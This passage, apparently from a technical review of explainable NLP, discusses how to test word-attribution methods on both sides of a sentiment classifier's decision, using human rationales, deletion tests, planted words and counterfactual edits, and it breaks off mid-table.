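Human annotators don't agree perfectly either. In 96 film reviews with two annotators each, DeYoung and colleagues compared each person's marks with the majority vote and found an average F1 of 0.80, with a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.99. The near-perfect recall suggests that a word counted only if both annotators marked it, since each annotator would then have marked almost every counted word. If so, the precision is more informative, because it means the second annotator marked about 69% of the words the first one marked. An F1 of around 0.7 may be a more realistic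 ceiling for a method than 0.8.

### Testing each map against each side

Scoring each map only against its own side misses some failures. A method might find the criticism when asked for negative evidence, but find it equally well when asked for positive evidence. Comparing both maps with both sets of annotations reveals this. For the running example, the token F1 scores are:

| Words selected | Against "great acting" | Against "dull plot" |
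|---|---|---|
| Top two for the positive class | Signed 1.0, absolute 0.5 | Signed 0, absolute 0.5 |
| Top two for the negative class | Signed 0, absolute 0.5 | Signed 1.0, absolute 0.5 |

This layout is a proposal, and none of the studies discussed here reports all four cells. A good method should score high where the class and the annotations match and low where they don't. The average of the matched cells minus the average of the mismatched cells is 1 for the signed map, 0 for the absolute map and −1 for a map with every sign reversed.

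The subtraction also shows a weakness of F1. A method that highlights the whole sentence has a precision of 0.4 and a recall of 1 for either side, so its F1 is 0.57 in all four cells. That is higher than the absolute map's 0.5, although highlighting everything provides no information. The difference between matched and mismatched cells is zero for both methods.

Datasets with one-sided annotations can fill half the table. In a positive film review, the tester can compare both maps with the marked praise. The map for the negative class should match the praise worse than a random ranking would, since it should rank the praise last. If it does better than random, the method is finding sentiment words without separating the sides. But passing this check doesn't show that the words at the top of the negative map are criticism, because they could equally be neutral words.

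Some texts have no annotated evidence for one side. Recall for that side is then undefined, and F1 is either undefined or zero, depending on the software. It is more useful to leave these texts out of that side's F1 average and report how many words the method selected for that side, which should be close to zero.

### Film reviews: agreement on the factual side

Brinner and Zarrieß used the fuller ERASER annotations when they compared MaRC with other methods. Their agreement scores for the true label were:

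| Method | Token F1 | Average precision | Span F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaRC | 0.473 | 0.469 | 0.163 |
| Occlusion | 0.432 | 0.448 | 0.125 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.428 | 0.439 | 0.079 |
| Gradient × input, norm | 0.436 | 0.396 | 0.040 |
| Gradient, norm | 0.435 | 0.392 | 0.040 |
| Integrated gradients, signed sum | 0.431 | 0.381 | 0.071 |
| LIME | 0.436 | 0.380 | 0.076 |
| Integrated gradients, norm | 0.428 | 0.369 | 0.036 |
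| Gradient × input, signed sum | 0.425 | 0.340 | 0.084 |
| Gradient, signed sum | 0.425 | 0.340 | 0.076 |

LIME hides random groups of words and fits a linear model to the resulting changes in the classifier's output.

People marked 31.4% of the words, so highlighting an entire review would give a precision of 0.314, a recall of 1 and a token F1 of about 0.48. MaRC's score of 0.473 is no better. The methods selected far less text, so they did find some of the evidence, but token F1 alone doesn't measure how much.

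Average precision separates the methods more clearly. The signed sum of gradient × input scores 0.340, barely above the 0.316 that Brinner and Zarrieß report for random scores on the same kind of test in their later paper on RTP, the classifier that produces its own masks. MaRC is well above that baseline. The comparison is approximate because in the later paper they measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is close to average precision but not strictly comparable.

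Keeping the sign lowered the average precision of gradient × input from 0.396 to 0.340, although the sign is needed to separate the two sides. This was probably because many of the signs were wrong, as the behaviour of the same classifier suggested. Another likely reason is that the norm lost little by ignoring the sign. A reviewer who likes a film mostly uses words of praise, so a method that finds sentiment words of either kind will mostly find the marked ones. On the counterfactual side, the norm would return the same words, and most of them would be wrong. For integrated gradients, the signed sum did slightly better than the norm, at 0.381 against 0.369.

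MaRC's largest lead is in span F1, even though Brinner and Zarrieß tried to improve the other methods' scores on it, for example by having occlusion remove five tokens at a time. Much of the lead comes from MaRC's smoothness term, which favours connected phrases. Without it, MaRC's span F1 fell to 0.091 and its average precision to 0.425. People mark phrases, so a method that favours phrases will match their annotations more closely, whether or not the classifier treats the words as a unit.

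### RTP and the effect of training

The RTP paper repeats the comparison with more methods and better control over length. For one measure, called "F1 at equal length" below, exactly as many words are selected as people marked in each review, so a method can't raise its score by highlighting more. The paper also measures phrase overlap, but unlike span F1, it scores each selected or marked phrase by its best overlap with any phrase in the other set, so partial matches earn partial credit.

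| Method | Area under the precision-recall curve | F1 at equal length | Phrase overlap at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.316 | 0.312 | 0.002 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.376 | 0.371 | 0.009 |
| CAR | 0.384 | 0.376 | 0.013 |
| Occlusion | 0.409 | 0.377 | 0.079 |
| MaRC | 0.428 | 0.423 | 0.118 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.442 | 0.426 | 0.020 |
| Selector and predictor trained together | 0.516 | 0.508 | 0.066 |
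| Network trained to imitate MaRC | 0.565 | 0.534 | 0.104 |
| RTP | 0.567 | 0.544 | 0.195 |
| Network trained on human annotations | 0.670 | 0.626 | 0.169 |

Of the methods trained without human annotations, RTP comes closest to matching them. Its phrase overlap is even higher than that of the network trained on human annotations. Brinner and Zarrieß attribute this to that network's training on passages marked in 2007, which are shorter than those in the test set.

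Shapley sampling scored higher than MaRC in the later study, but MaRC led by 0.469 to 0.439 in the earlier one. The later study used an updated version of MaRC and a different measure. A gap of a few hundredths on 200 reviews is too small a basis for choosing between them.

The network trained to imitate MaRC matches the human annotations much better than MaRC itself does (0.565 against 0.428), even though it was trained only on MaRC's maps and not on the annotations. As with RTP, the oddities of individual reviews may have cancelled out in training. But if the classifier did rely on something odd in a particular review, the imitator might leave that out too, and its agreement with the annotations would rise while its map became a less accurate account of the classifier.

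RTP also benefited somewhat from the annotations. After each round of training, Brinner and Zarrieß tested the model on validation reviews and kept the version with the best combination of classification performance and agreement with the marked words. Methods such as MaRC explain a fixed classifier, so they have no training rounds to choose from.

CAR does poorly in this comparison, well behind the pair of networks that produces a single rationale regardless of class. Brinner and Zarrieß reimplemented CAR with BERT and one shared selector for all classes, so the result may not reflect the original design. The original CAR did much better against a method of the same type on the Amazon reviews, where the annotations separate the two sides.

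### Amazon reviews: agreement on both sides

Chang and colleagues compared CAR with POST-EXP, which trains selectors to explain a fixed classifier, and with RNP, which trains a selector and predictor together and gives only one rationale per text. The target for all three was to select about 20% of the words on the factual side.

| Reviews and side | Method | Words selected | Precision | Recall | F1 |
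|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books, factual | RNP | 18.6% | 0.551 | 0.201 | 0.295 |
| Books, factual | POST-EXP | 20.2% | 0.645 | 0.288 | 0.398 |
| Books, factual | CAR | 20.9% | 0.687 | 0.319 | 0.436 |
| Books, counterfactual | POST-EXP | 27.9% | 0.702 | 0.358 | 0.474 |
| Books, counterfactual | CAR | 15.2% | 0.722 | 0.202 | 0.315 |
| Electronics, factual | RNP | 20.7% | 0.497 | 0.228 | 0.313 |
| Electronics, factual | POST-EXP | 18.6% | 0.641 | 0.278 | 0.388 |
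| Electronics, factual | CAR | 21.2% | 0.700 | 0.347 | 0.464 |
| Electronics, counterfactual | POST-EXP | 15.3% | 0.726 | 0.195 | 0.307 |
| Electronics, counterfactual | CAR | 10.2% | 0.764 | 0.136 | 0.231 |

On the factual side, the three methods selected similar amounts of text, and CAR had the highest precision, recall and F1 for both products. On the counterfactual side, CAR again had higher precision, but POST-EXP had higher recall and F1.

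Comparing the counterfactual F1 scores is unfair because POST-EXP selected nearly twice as many words as CAR in book reviews and about 50% more in electronics reviews. Chang and colleagues applied the same length penalty to both sides during training and chose their settings based only on the length of the factual rationales, so they had no control over the length of the counterfactual ones.

We can calculate the size of this effect from the table. Multiplying the share of words selected by the precision, then dividing by the recall, gives the share of words that the annotations mark. For the counterfactual side of the book reviews, this is about 54% using either method's figures. Randomly selecting 27.9% of the words would give a precision of about 0.54, a recall of 0.279 and an F1 of about 0.37, which is higher than CAR's 0.315. Even if every word CAR selected had been correct, its F1 could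 not have exceeded 0.44, whereas POST-EXP could have reached 0.68.

Precision is a better guide here, but it can still favor a method that selects fewer words, since those may be only the clearest cases. On the counterfactual side, CAR's precision is higher by 0.02 for books and 0.04 for electronics. Because these differences are small and CAR also selects less text, they don't establish that either method is better at finding counterfactual evidence.

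Counterfactual evidence seems harder to find than factual evidence once precision is compared with chance. CAR's raw precision is higher on the counterfactual side, at 0.722 against 0.687 for books, but the annotations mark only about 45% of the words on the factual side, so random selection would do worse there. CAR beats chance by about 0.24 on the factual side and 0.18 on the counterfactual side for books, and by about 0.27 and 0.19 for electronics. POST-EXP's margin over chance is also smaller on the counterfactual side, but the drop is less than CAR's. These estimates are rough, because the figures for RNP imply that the annotations mark a somewhat higher share of the words on the factual side.

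The estimated shares for the two sides add up to about 100%, so nearly every word in these reviews appears to count as evidence for one label or the other. A method can score a hit by selecting "the" from the correct half of the review. This dataset therefore mainly tests whether a method selects words from the correct section, and is a much weaker test of whether it selects the right words within that section.

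The reported scores are probably a little optimistic for all three methods. Chang and colleagues had too few annotated reviews to set some aside for tuning, so they tried five values for each setting and reported the best test result among those that gave factual rationales of the right length.

The annotations in the beer reviews mark passages about a topic, whether they praise or criticize it. CAR had the highest F1 for appearance (0.599, against 0.562 for RNP) and palate (0.509 against 0.475), but for aroma it reached only 0.401 against RNP's 0.573. Chang and colleagues suggest that the marked passages about aroma often mix praise with criticism, so a method that correctly selects only the praise misses the annotated criticism. They add that CAR also loses precision because it sometimes fills its quota with praise for other aspects.

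A fairer two-sided comparison would set the number of selected words separately for each class and text, and use that number for every method. Taking the number from the annotations, as in the RTP paper, works well for ranking methods. But it also supplies the amount of evidence in advance, so the test wouldn't reveal a method that can't detect when there is none. The tester can check for this by also recording how many words each method selects when no number is set.

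### Problems with human annotations as a standard

All these scores depend on the assumption that the words people mark are the right answer. Carton and colleagues tested this assumption by treating the human annotations as rationales and measuring how well they explained four kinds of model, from logistic regression to RoBERTa. They used six datasets, including the film reviews and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank.

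Given only the words that annotators had marked, the models often became much less confident in their original predictions. RoBERTa was the most accurate model, but in five of the six datasets the marked words supported its predictions less well than those of logistic regression or a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. An attribution that matched the annotations perfectly would therefore have been a poor account of what RoBERTa's predictions depended on.

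Carton and colleagues trace such failures to both people and models. In one example, the task is to check a claim about the release date of the album *No Way Out*. The annotator marked the date but not the title, without which the date proves nothing, so a low score for the human rationale is the annotator's fault. In another, one sentence says that a man "sits" on a couch and the other says that he is "laying" on it. The annotator marked these two words, which do show the contradiction, so a low score is the fault of the model, which hadn't learned to recognise it.

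Removing the words people had marked in film reviews reduced RoBERTa's confidence more when the review was negative than when it was positive, although the amounts marked were similar in both. The difference remained after Carton and colleagues allowed for the model's tendency to favour one label when given an empty text. The same level of agreement with people may therefore mean different things for positive and negative reviews, which is a reason to report results separately for each label as well as for each side.

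Of the six datasets, the film reviews had the second-largest drop in RoBERTa's confidence when the marked words were removed, even though the annotators had not tried to mark everything. The words people mark in film reviews evidently include many that a classifier uses, so agreement with them is some evidence about the model, but not enough to replace a direct test of its behaviour.

More fundamentally, a model may have reasons that no annotator would share. Eberle and colleagues found words such as "she" and "he" among the highest-scoring words when models classified nurses and surgeons, but none of the human rationales contained such words. In their data, 91% of the nurses were women and 85% of the surgeons were men, so the models had a statistical reason to use gender. An attribution map that reveals this scores lower because it differs from the human rationales, even though a developer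 would want to know about it. A film-review classifier that relied on an actor's name would create the same problem.

Eberle and colleagues also warn against treating marked words as a record of how people think. Annotators explain a decision after making it or being told it, and may leave out much of what influenced them. In film-review sentences for which other researchers had tracked readers' eye movements, the words people looked at longest agreed only moderately with the words annotators marked (Cohen's kappa was 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The model's rationales agreed better with the marked words, at 0.46.

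Brinner and Zarrieß reply that an explanation's similarity to human rationales can be valuable in itself, depending on the use, even when the explanation doesn't perfectly match the model's reasoning. This is convincing when the reader wants to find evidence in a text. Someone checking hundreds of reviews for complaints needs a method that highlights complaints, and how the classifier arrived at its label hardly matters. The argument is much less convincing when the reader wants to know whether to trust the classifier, because a method can highlight sensible words that the model ignores. Brinner and Zarrieß also accept that if a network doesn't reason as people do, an accurate explanation of it won't make sense to people.

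Agreement with annotators might still be useful for comparing methods that explain the same classifier. If the classifier departs from human reasoning, agreement should fall for all the methods, and the method with the highest agreement may still be the one that explains the classifier most accurately. But this holds only if nothing else about the methods affects their agreement. MaRC's preference for phrases and the training of the network that imitates MaRC both raise agreement without necessarily explaining the classifier better. Agreement is more informative when two methods differ only in how they interpret the model, such as the signed sum and the norm of the same gradients.

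### ExpNet: learning from human annotations

Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, goes further by training on human annotations. His method, ExpNet, is a small network that learns to predict, from a BERT classifier's attention weights, which words people would mark. For each word or word piece, it takes the attention weights between that piece of text and BERT's classification marker, in both directions, from each of the 12 heads in the last layer. These 24 numbers pass through a hidden layer of 16 units to produce a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only ExpNet's 417 parameters and leaves BERT unchanged.

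Mihaila tested ExpNet on sentiment in film-review sentences, hate speech and grammatical errors. For each task, he trained it only on rationales from the other two. On sentiment, its token F1 was 0.398, compared with 0.350 for the best of 13 other methods. It also led on hate speech, with 0.473 against 0.396, and on grammar, with 0.468 against 0.356. Because the test tasks were new to ExpNet, it is less likely that it scored well just by memorising the words people mark.

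People marked the training rationales for hate speech, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, wrote those for sentiment and grammar. ExpNet had therefore learned from both human and machine annotations when Mihaila tested it on sentiment. Two people annotated each of the 436 test sentences for sentiment, and they agreed well.

The comparison also lets only ExpNet vary how many words it selects. ExpNet selects every word that scores above 0.5, so it can choose one word in a simple sentence and six in a complicated one. Mihaila had the other methods select exactly three words in every sentiment sentence, the average length of a human rationale in that dataset. Some of ExpNet's advantage may come from this flexibility rather than from better scores.

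Mihaila argues that agreement with people is a more principled test than faithfulness when the stakes are high, partly because tests that delete words create unnatural texts. But a persuasive but false explanation also does the most harm when the stakes are high. ExpNet learns to predict which words annotators would mark, and its training does not test whether those words affect the classifier. Mihaila also trained and scored it only on texts that BERT had labelled correctly, so it is untested on the errors a user might want to understand.

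The main limitation of ExpNet for a two-sided test is that it gives each word a single unsigned score between 0 and 1, with no way to request scores for a particular class. It might mark "great", "dull" or both, but it would return the same words as evidence for either label, so both rows of the two-by-two table would be identical. It also always selects at least one word, on the assumption that every prediction has some supporting evidence, which is reasonable for the predicted label but not for the opposite one.

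Training a separate ExpNet for each class would require annotations for both sides. It would probably also require different inputs, because attention weights don't show which label a word favours. One way to add that information would be to multiply the weights by the gradient of the contrast score.

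## Testing each side against the model's behaviour

A tester can check whether a classifier uses the words in a rationale by changing the text and running the classifier again. If "dull" and "plot" support the negative label, removing them should make that label less probable, and keeping only those two words should make it more probable.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness for either class

Both measures work for any class k. If R is a rationale for k in the text x, then

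comprehensiveness = p_k(x) − p_k(x without R)

sufficiency = p_k(x) − p_k(R alone)

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, use the predicted class for k, and Brinner and Zarrieß use the true one. A two-sided test uses each class in turn, with its own rationale:

| Class and rationale | Full text | Rationale removed | Comprehensiveness | Rationale only | Sufficiency |
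|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, "great acting" | 0.622 | 0.063 | 0.559 | 0.961 | −0.339 |
| Negative, "dull plot" | 0.378 | 0.039 | 0.339 | 0.937 | −0.559 |

Each rationale has to be scored by the probability of the class it supports. Scoring "dull plot" by the positive probability would give a comprehensiveness of −0.339, which looks like a failure even though the phrase is correct evidence for the negative class.

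Papers often treat a sufficiency of zero as close to ideal, because the rationale alone then gives the label the same probability as the full text. On the counterfactual side, a good rationale should score well below zero. The full text gives the negative label a probability of only 0.378 because "great" counts against it. Keeping only "dull plot" removes "great", so the probability rises. The same can happen on the factual side when the text contains opposing evidence, as it does for "great acting".

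Comprehensiveness has the opposite problem. A probability can't fall below zero, so the comprehensiveness of a counterfactual rationale can't exceed the class's initial probability. If other words raised the example's contrast score to 8, the negative label would start with a probability of 0.0003, and removing "dull plot" could lower it by at most that much, even though the contrast score would still change by 2.7. For confident predictions, the tester should therefore report changes in both the contrast score and the probability.

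### What a one-sided test leaves out

With two classes and a mirrored map, the words that rank highest for the negative label rank lowest for the positive label. Tests of the factual side often measure little about how those words are ranked. Hase and colleagues, for example, keep or remove between 5% and 50% of the words. Removing the top 5% tests the top of the ranking, while keeping the top 50% discards the lower half. The order within that half never affects the result, so a method could rank "but" below "dull" without lowering its score.

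Testing the counterfactual class on small rationales fills this gap, but averaging over rationales of every size does not. Removing the 30% of words that rank highest for the negative label leaves the 70% that rank highest for the positive label. Comprehensiveness for the negative label at 30% and sufficiency for the positive label at 70% therefore use the same altered text and differ only in sign.

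Brinner and Zarrieß average over 19 sizes, from 5% to 95% of the words in steps of 5%. Each size's complement is also in that list, so for a mirrored map, the average counterfactual comprehensiveness is the negative of the average factual sufficiency, and the average counterfactual sufficiency is the negative of the average factual comprehensiveness. A tester who wants new information about the counterfactual side should report the results for small rationales, such as 5%, 10% and 20%, separately.

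### Film reviews: the behaviour scores

Brinner and Zarrieß compute their scores for the true label and replace removed words with padding tokens. The last column below subtracts sufficiency from comprehensiveness. A random ranking should score about zero in this column because the 19 sizes are symmetric.

| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value sampling | 0.728 | close to 0 | over 0.7 |
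| MaRC | 0.518 | 0.028 | 0.490 |
| Integrated gradients, signed sum | 0.528 | 0.048 | 0.480 |
| LIME | 0.496 | 0.047 | 0.449 |
| Occlusion | 0.415 | 0.022 | 0.393 |
| Gradient × input, norm | 0.292 | 0.136 | 0.156 |
| Gradient, norm | 0.287 | 0.132 | 0.155 |
| Integrated gradients, norm | 0.274 | 0.122 | 0.152 |
| Gradient × input, signed sum | 0.248 | 0.239 | 0.009 |
| Gradient, signed sum | 0.246 | 0.260 | −0.014 |

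Keeping the sign helps integrated gradients but hurts gradient × input. By these measures, signed gradient × input ranks words hardly better than chance (last column).

The same table implies scores for the counterfactual side. The signed maps reverse when the tester asks for the other label, so integrated gradients would have a comprehensiveness of −0.048 and a sufficiency of −0.528. The norm returns the same words for both labels, and removing words that support one label helps the other, so its counterfactual comprehensiveness would be −0.274 and its sufficiency −0.122. Both scores are worse than those for integrated gradients.

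For gradient × input, the signed sum would also score better than the norm on the counterfactual side, with a comprehensiveness of −0.239 against −0.292 and a sufficiency of −0.248 against −0.136. These better scores are not a sign of accuracy, because the signed sum's ranking is nearly random and so does less harm there than the norm's, which puts the praise near the top.

Shapley sampling leads partly because it resembles the test. Brinner and Zarrieß used 25 random orders per review, each starting from padding tokens, so a word's score reflects its effect in texts with anywhere from few to many real words. The test uses the same range of partly padded texts. By contrast, occlusion uses only texts with one short gap, and a plain gradient is computed only on the full text.

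The lead still shows that Shapley sampling predicts how this classifier responds to padding, but the method might not lead by as much if the tester deleted the words or used another replacement. MaRC has a similar advantage, since its search directly optimises the probability of the class in the rationale and in the remainder. Removing the remainder term lowered its comprehensiveness from 0.518 to 0.304. Removing the smoothness term instead raised comprehensiveness slightly, to 0.535, so favouring phrases, which helped MaRC match the annotators, did not help it here.

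### The objection that deletion makes unnatural texts

A review with 90% of its words missing is unlike anything the classifier saw in training. Critics of deletion tests argue that a drop in confidence may come from the text being unfamiliar rather than the lost evidence.

Hase and colleagues think this objection needs refining. They argue that, for a given trained model, replacing the words clearly caused the drop. But people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, and the output on unfamiliar inputs depends heavily on the random starting weights and training settings, which no one wants the explanation to describe.

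They illustrate this with a BERT classifier trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary. Masking the word always leaves the same input, a lone mask token, which never appeared in training. Every importance score then depends on the classifier's one arbitrary prediction for that input.

Such a prediction can distort the results for the two sides in opposite ways. Suppose the classifier gives "great" a positive probability of 0.95, "dull" a negative probability of 0.92, and the lone mask token a negative probability of 0.90. Masking "great" lowers the positive probability by 0.85, while masking "dull" lowers the negative probability by only 0.02. The method would seem to find positive evidence well and negative evidence badly, although the difference comes entirely from the mask token.

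To find out which replacements do the least damage, Hase and colleagues trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa classifiers on each of two datasets. One was SST-2, the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, and the other was SNLI, in which the model decides how two sentences are logically related. They removed the same random 20%, 50% or 80% of the words in five ways and compared the accuracy that remained:

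- blocking the network's attention to the word
- substituting a mask token
- cutting the word out
- setting its embedding to zero
- averaging the predictions over plausible words that a language model suggests

Mask tokens and blocking attention worked best. With BERT on SST-2, zero embeddings were up to 10.45 points worse than mask tokens. With RoBERTa, cutting words out was up to 4.72 points worse than blocking attention. Averaging over plausible words produces the most natural sentences, but it was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best technique, possibly because the suggested words add their own sentiment.

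Their main remedy is to train the model on such texts. For each training example, they added a copy with the same label that kept a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. This improved accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points and reduced accuracy on ordinary texts by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets.

Retraining also changed which explanations looked best. On SNLI, a gradient-based search method had a sufficiency of 17.55 points with ordinary classifiers, far better than the 43.76 of integrated gradients (lower is better). With retrained classifiers, the two methods scored 33.98 and 32.91, so the large lead disappeared. Trying random selections and keeping the best one gave −1.54 with ordinary classifiers and 15.38 with retrained ones. Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar texts make the measures easier to satisfy, because a search can more easily find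 some set of words that drives the confidence close to 0 or 1.

The remedy has two limits for a two-sided test. It produces a new classifier, so it can't fix an explanation of one already in use. It also gives every fragment the label of the whole review, so "dull plot" would be labelled positive whenever it came from a favourable review. The new classifier should therefore learn how often reviews containing the fragment are negative. That quantity is sensible but less extreme, so counterfactual sufficiency may look weaker.

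If retraining isn't possible, the tester can repeat the test with two kinds of replacement and report whether the methods rank in the same order both times. Two other kinds of test avoid large deletions, and their correct answers are better known.

### Planting a word for each class

In the simplest version of their planted-word test, Bastings and colleagues always paired one made-up word with the positive label and another with the negative label. They inserted these words into copies of real reviews, changed the labels to match and added the copies to the training data, making it 20% larger.

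Two checks confirmed that the classifiers used the planted words. Classifiers trained on the mixed data scored close to 100% on test texts whose labels followed the planted words. Classifiers trained only on the original data scored 50% on the same texts, so nothing else in the texts indicated the label.

In a harder version, both planted words appeared and their order determined the label. The table shows the share of planted words that each method ranked at the top for BERT, where "top" means the first word for a single planted word and the first two for a pair:

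| Method | Short reviews, single word | Long reviews, single word | Long reviews, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, logit, mask baseline | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.50 |

The gradient norm does best here but did poorly in Brinner and Zarrieß's deletion test. These results are compatible. A planted word decides the label alone, so a method only has to identify it as important. Ordinary reviews contain evidence for both sides, and the norm selects both kinds together. In the running example, removing "great" and "dull" lowers the positive probability by only 0.122 because their effects largely cancel, whereas removing "great acting" lowers it by 0.559.

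The results also depend on the network. For LSTMs, gradient × input found the single planted word every time in both kinds of review, but the gradient norm found only about half of the words in ordered pairs. A tester should run the planted-word test on the same kind of classifier that the method will later explain.

Bastings and colleagues measured only whether a method found the words behind the prediction. Their test can be extended to both sides. The training data would include texts with only the positive word, texts with only the negative word, and texts with both, half of them labelled positive and half negative. The tester would then apply the method to texts that contain both words and check whether the positive map ranks the positive word first and the negative map ranks the negative word first.

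The classifier must treat the two planted words as opposing evidence, and the tester can check this by deleting each one separately. Suppose the words contribute 4 and −4 to the contrast score, and the tester inserts both into "great acting but dull plot", which scores 0.5. The contributions cancel, so the score stays at 0.5. Deleting only the positive planted word should raise the negative probability from 0.378 to 0.971, and deleting only the negative one should raise the positive probability from 0.622 to 0.989. If a trained network doesn't behave roughly like this, it has learned some other rule for texts with both words, and the expected answer no longer applies.

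The norm ranks words identically for both labels, so it could put the correct word first for at most one of them, and its average precision over the two sides couldn't exceed 50%. Even a high score wouldn't guarantee that a method can find subtle criticism, because planted words are much stronger and simpler than most real evidence.

### Edited reviews as an answer key

Another way to learn which words matter is to compare two versions of a review that have different labels. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, worked with about 1,700 film reviews that people had revised to fit the opposite label, under instructions to change only what was necessary. A review of a horror film still described it as a horror film, for example, even though the word "horror" is more common in negative reviews.

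Kaushik and colleagues tested whether the changed words carried the sentiment by replacing them with random words in the training data. A support vector machine, an older type of classifier, had reached 87.8% accuracy on film reviews and 79.9% on Yelp reviews. Replacing the changed words lowered its accuracy by about 11% on film reviews and 28.7% on Yelp. Replacing everything else instead lowered accuracy by about 10% on film reviews but raised it by 1.5% on Yelp. The changed words evidently carried sentiment that applies to both films and restaurants. Words selected by attention did not show this pattern.

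That experiment retrained the classifier each time, so it validates the answer key rather than an explanation of a particular classifier. To test an attribution method, the tester can take pairs whose two versions the classifier labels correctly, compute the map for the original, and check whether the changed words rank near the top. Only the edited words differ between the two versions, so the edit must account for the whole change in the classifier's output.

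If an editor changes the running example to "awful acting but dull plot", the positive map of the original should rank "great" first. But this pair doesn't test the negative side, because "dull plot" already fits the new label. Testing this counterfactual side requires an edit that reverses the criticism and keeps the praise, such as "great acting and clever plot". The label stays positive, the negative probability should fall, and the negative map of the original should highlight the words that the edit replaced.

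Replacing a word also adds new evidence, which can mislead the tester. If "awful" contributes −3.0 to the contrast score, replacing "but" with "awful" lowers the score from 0.5 to −2.5 and flips the label, even though "but" contributed nothing. The tester can catch this by also checking what happens when each replaced word is deleted instead. If deleting a word has no effect, a method shouldn't be penalised for ignoring it.

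Programs can make such edits for a particular classifier. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2021), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)*, trained a language model to fill gaps in a text so that it fits a given label. Their system blanks out the words with the largest gradient norms, fills the gaps to fit the opposite label, and searches for the smallest share of words it can blank out and still change the classifier's prediction. On 5,000 film reviews, it changed a RoBERTa classifier's prediction every time and altered an average of 17.3% of the words.

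These edits largely avoid the problem of unnatural texts. The edited reviews were about as predictable to another language model as the originals, with a ratio of 0.981 between its errors on the two, where 1 means no difference. The study also tests attribution indirectly. When Ross and colleagues blanked out random words instead of high-gradient words while training the editor, the final edits grew from 17.3% to 25.7% of the words. This shows that the gradient norm had located useful words, but because it has no sign, the result can't show which side they supported.

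### Reviews with no opposing evidence

A method that always returns evidence for the counterfactual class can look successful on mixed reviews. The tester should therefore include positive reviews with no criticism and negative reviews with no praise.

Sufficiency alone is not enough to detect the problem. In "great acting", a method forced to pick one word as negative evidence would choose "acting". Keeping only that word raises the probability of the negative label from 0.039 to 0.450, giving a sufficiency of −0.411. This seemingly strong score comes from removing "great". A blank text scores even better, because the model gives it a negative probability of 0.5.

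Comparing each rationale with a blank text removes this illusion. "Acting" scores 0.050 below the blank text, while "dull plot" in the running example scores 0.437 above it. Comprehensiveness also helps, because removing real negative evidence should make the negative label less probable. Removing "acting" from "great acting" instead makes it slightly more probable, at 0.047.

A neural network's prediction for a blank text may be arbitrary, so random words from the same review make a useful second baseline. If a method searches through hundreds of selections, it is fairer to compare it with the best of equally many random ones. Hase and colleagues did this with a fixed number of passes through the network for each explanation, typically 1,000. Random search had better sufficiency than LIME in nine of ten comparisons, so beating a single random selection is weak evidence for a method.

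Pairs of reviews make the control stronger. The tester takes a mixed review, makes a copy without the sentences that criticise the film, and uses the method to look for negative evidence in both versions. A good method that can choose how many words to return should return the criticism from the original and nothing from the copy.

### Language models as classifiers

A language model can classify a review by answering a prompt with the word "positive" or "negative". Everything above still applies if the tester uses the difference between the two words' logits as the contrast score. Two studies from 2026 show other things that can go wrong.

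*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) examined a softer form of deletion, which keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution score rather than removing a fixed number of words. A word with a score of 0.8, for example, is kept in 80% of the random samples. The test then measures how far the model's next-word probabilities move, relative to how far they move when the whole input is blank. Higher scores are better for both soft sufficiency, which measures how close the output stays to the original when high-scoring words are kept, and soft comprehensiveness, which measures how far it moves when they are removed.

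Soft sufficiency favours methods that give many words high scores. On film reviews with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average, while three common gradient-based methods kept 18 to 21. Random scores got 0.132 for soft sufficiency, compared with 0.089 for integrated gradients, only because they kept more of the review.

Huang and Chan correct this by raising every score in a map to the same power, chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share of words. For example, scores of 0.81 and 0.09 keep an average of 0.9 words out of two. Their square roots, 0.9 and 0.3, keep an average of 1.2 words and leave the ranking unchanged. They repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and summarise the results as the area under the curve.

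With this correction, all eight attribution methods beat random scores for soft sufficiency on both sets of film reviews, for both the Llama model and a Mistral model of similar size. But for soft comprehensiveness on the short reviews of SST-2, random scores ranked first of nine for one model, at 0.466, and second for the other, at 0.312 against 0.315 for Huang and Chan's own method. Across their tests, the methods had an advantage over random scores only when more than about half the words remained. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models need that much context or the methods rank the top words badly.

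The test needs two changes before it can separate the sides of a decision. It measures the distance between two sets of probabilities, which has no direction. In the running example, this distance is 0.45 when "great acting" is removed and 0.32 when "dull plot" is removed, so both count as important. Measuring the change in the contrast score would show that the two phrases push the decision in opposite directions.

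Negative scores also can't serve as probabilities. The tester can set them to zero, but zero stays zero when raised to any positive power, so the test never keeps those words. If only two of five words support the negative label, no power can make the test keep more than 40% of the words on average. The tester should compare methods only at shares of kept words that all of them can reach, which will often be small on the counterfactual side.

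In the study of self-explanations by Kalyvas and colleagues, each model first classified a film review, then edited it as little as possible to reverse its own label, and finally classified the edited version. The study covered four LLaMA models and six Qwen models, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. It tried a basic prompt, a version that kept the classification and the edit in one conversation, and a version that first had the model list the words behind its decision and then change only those. The results for five of the models were:

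| Model | Flips, basic prompt | Flips, one conversation | Flips, words listed first | Edits in marked passages, basic prompt | Edits in marked passages, words listed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 1B | 3.0% | 6.0% | 3.5% | 33.3% | 29.5% |
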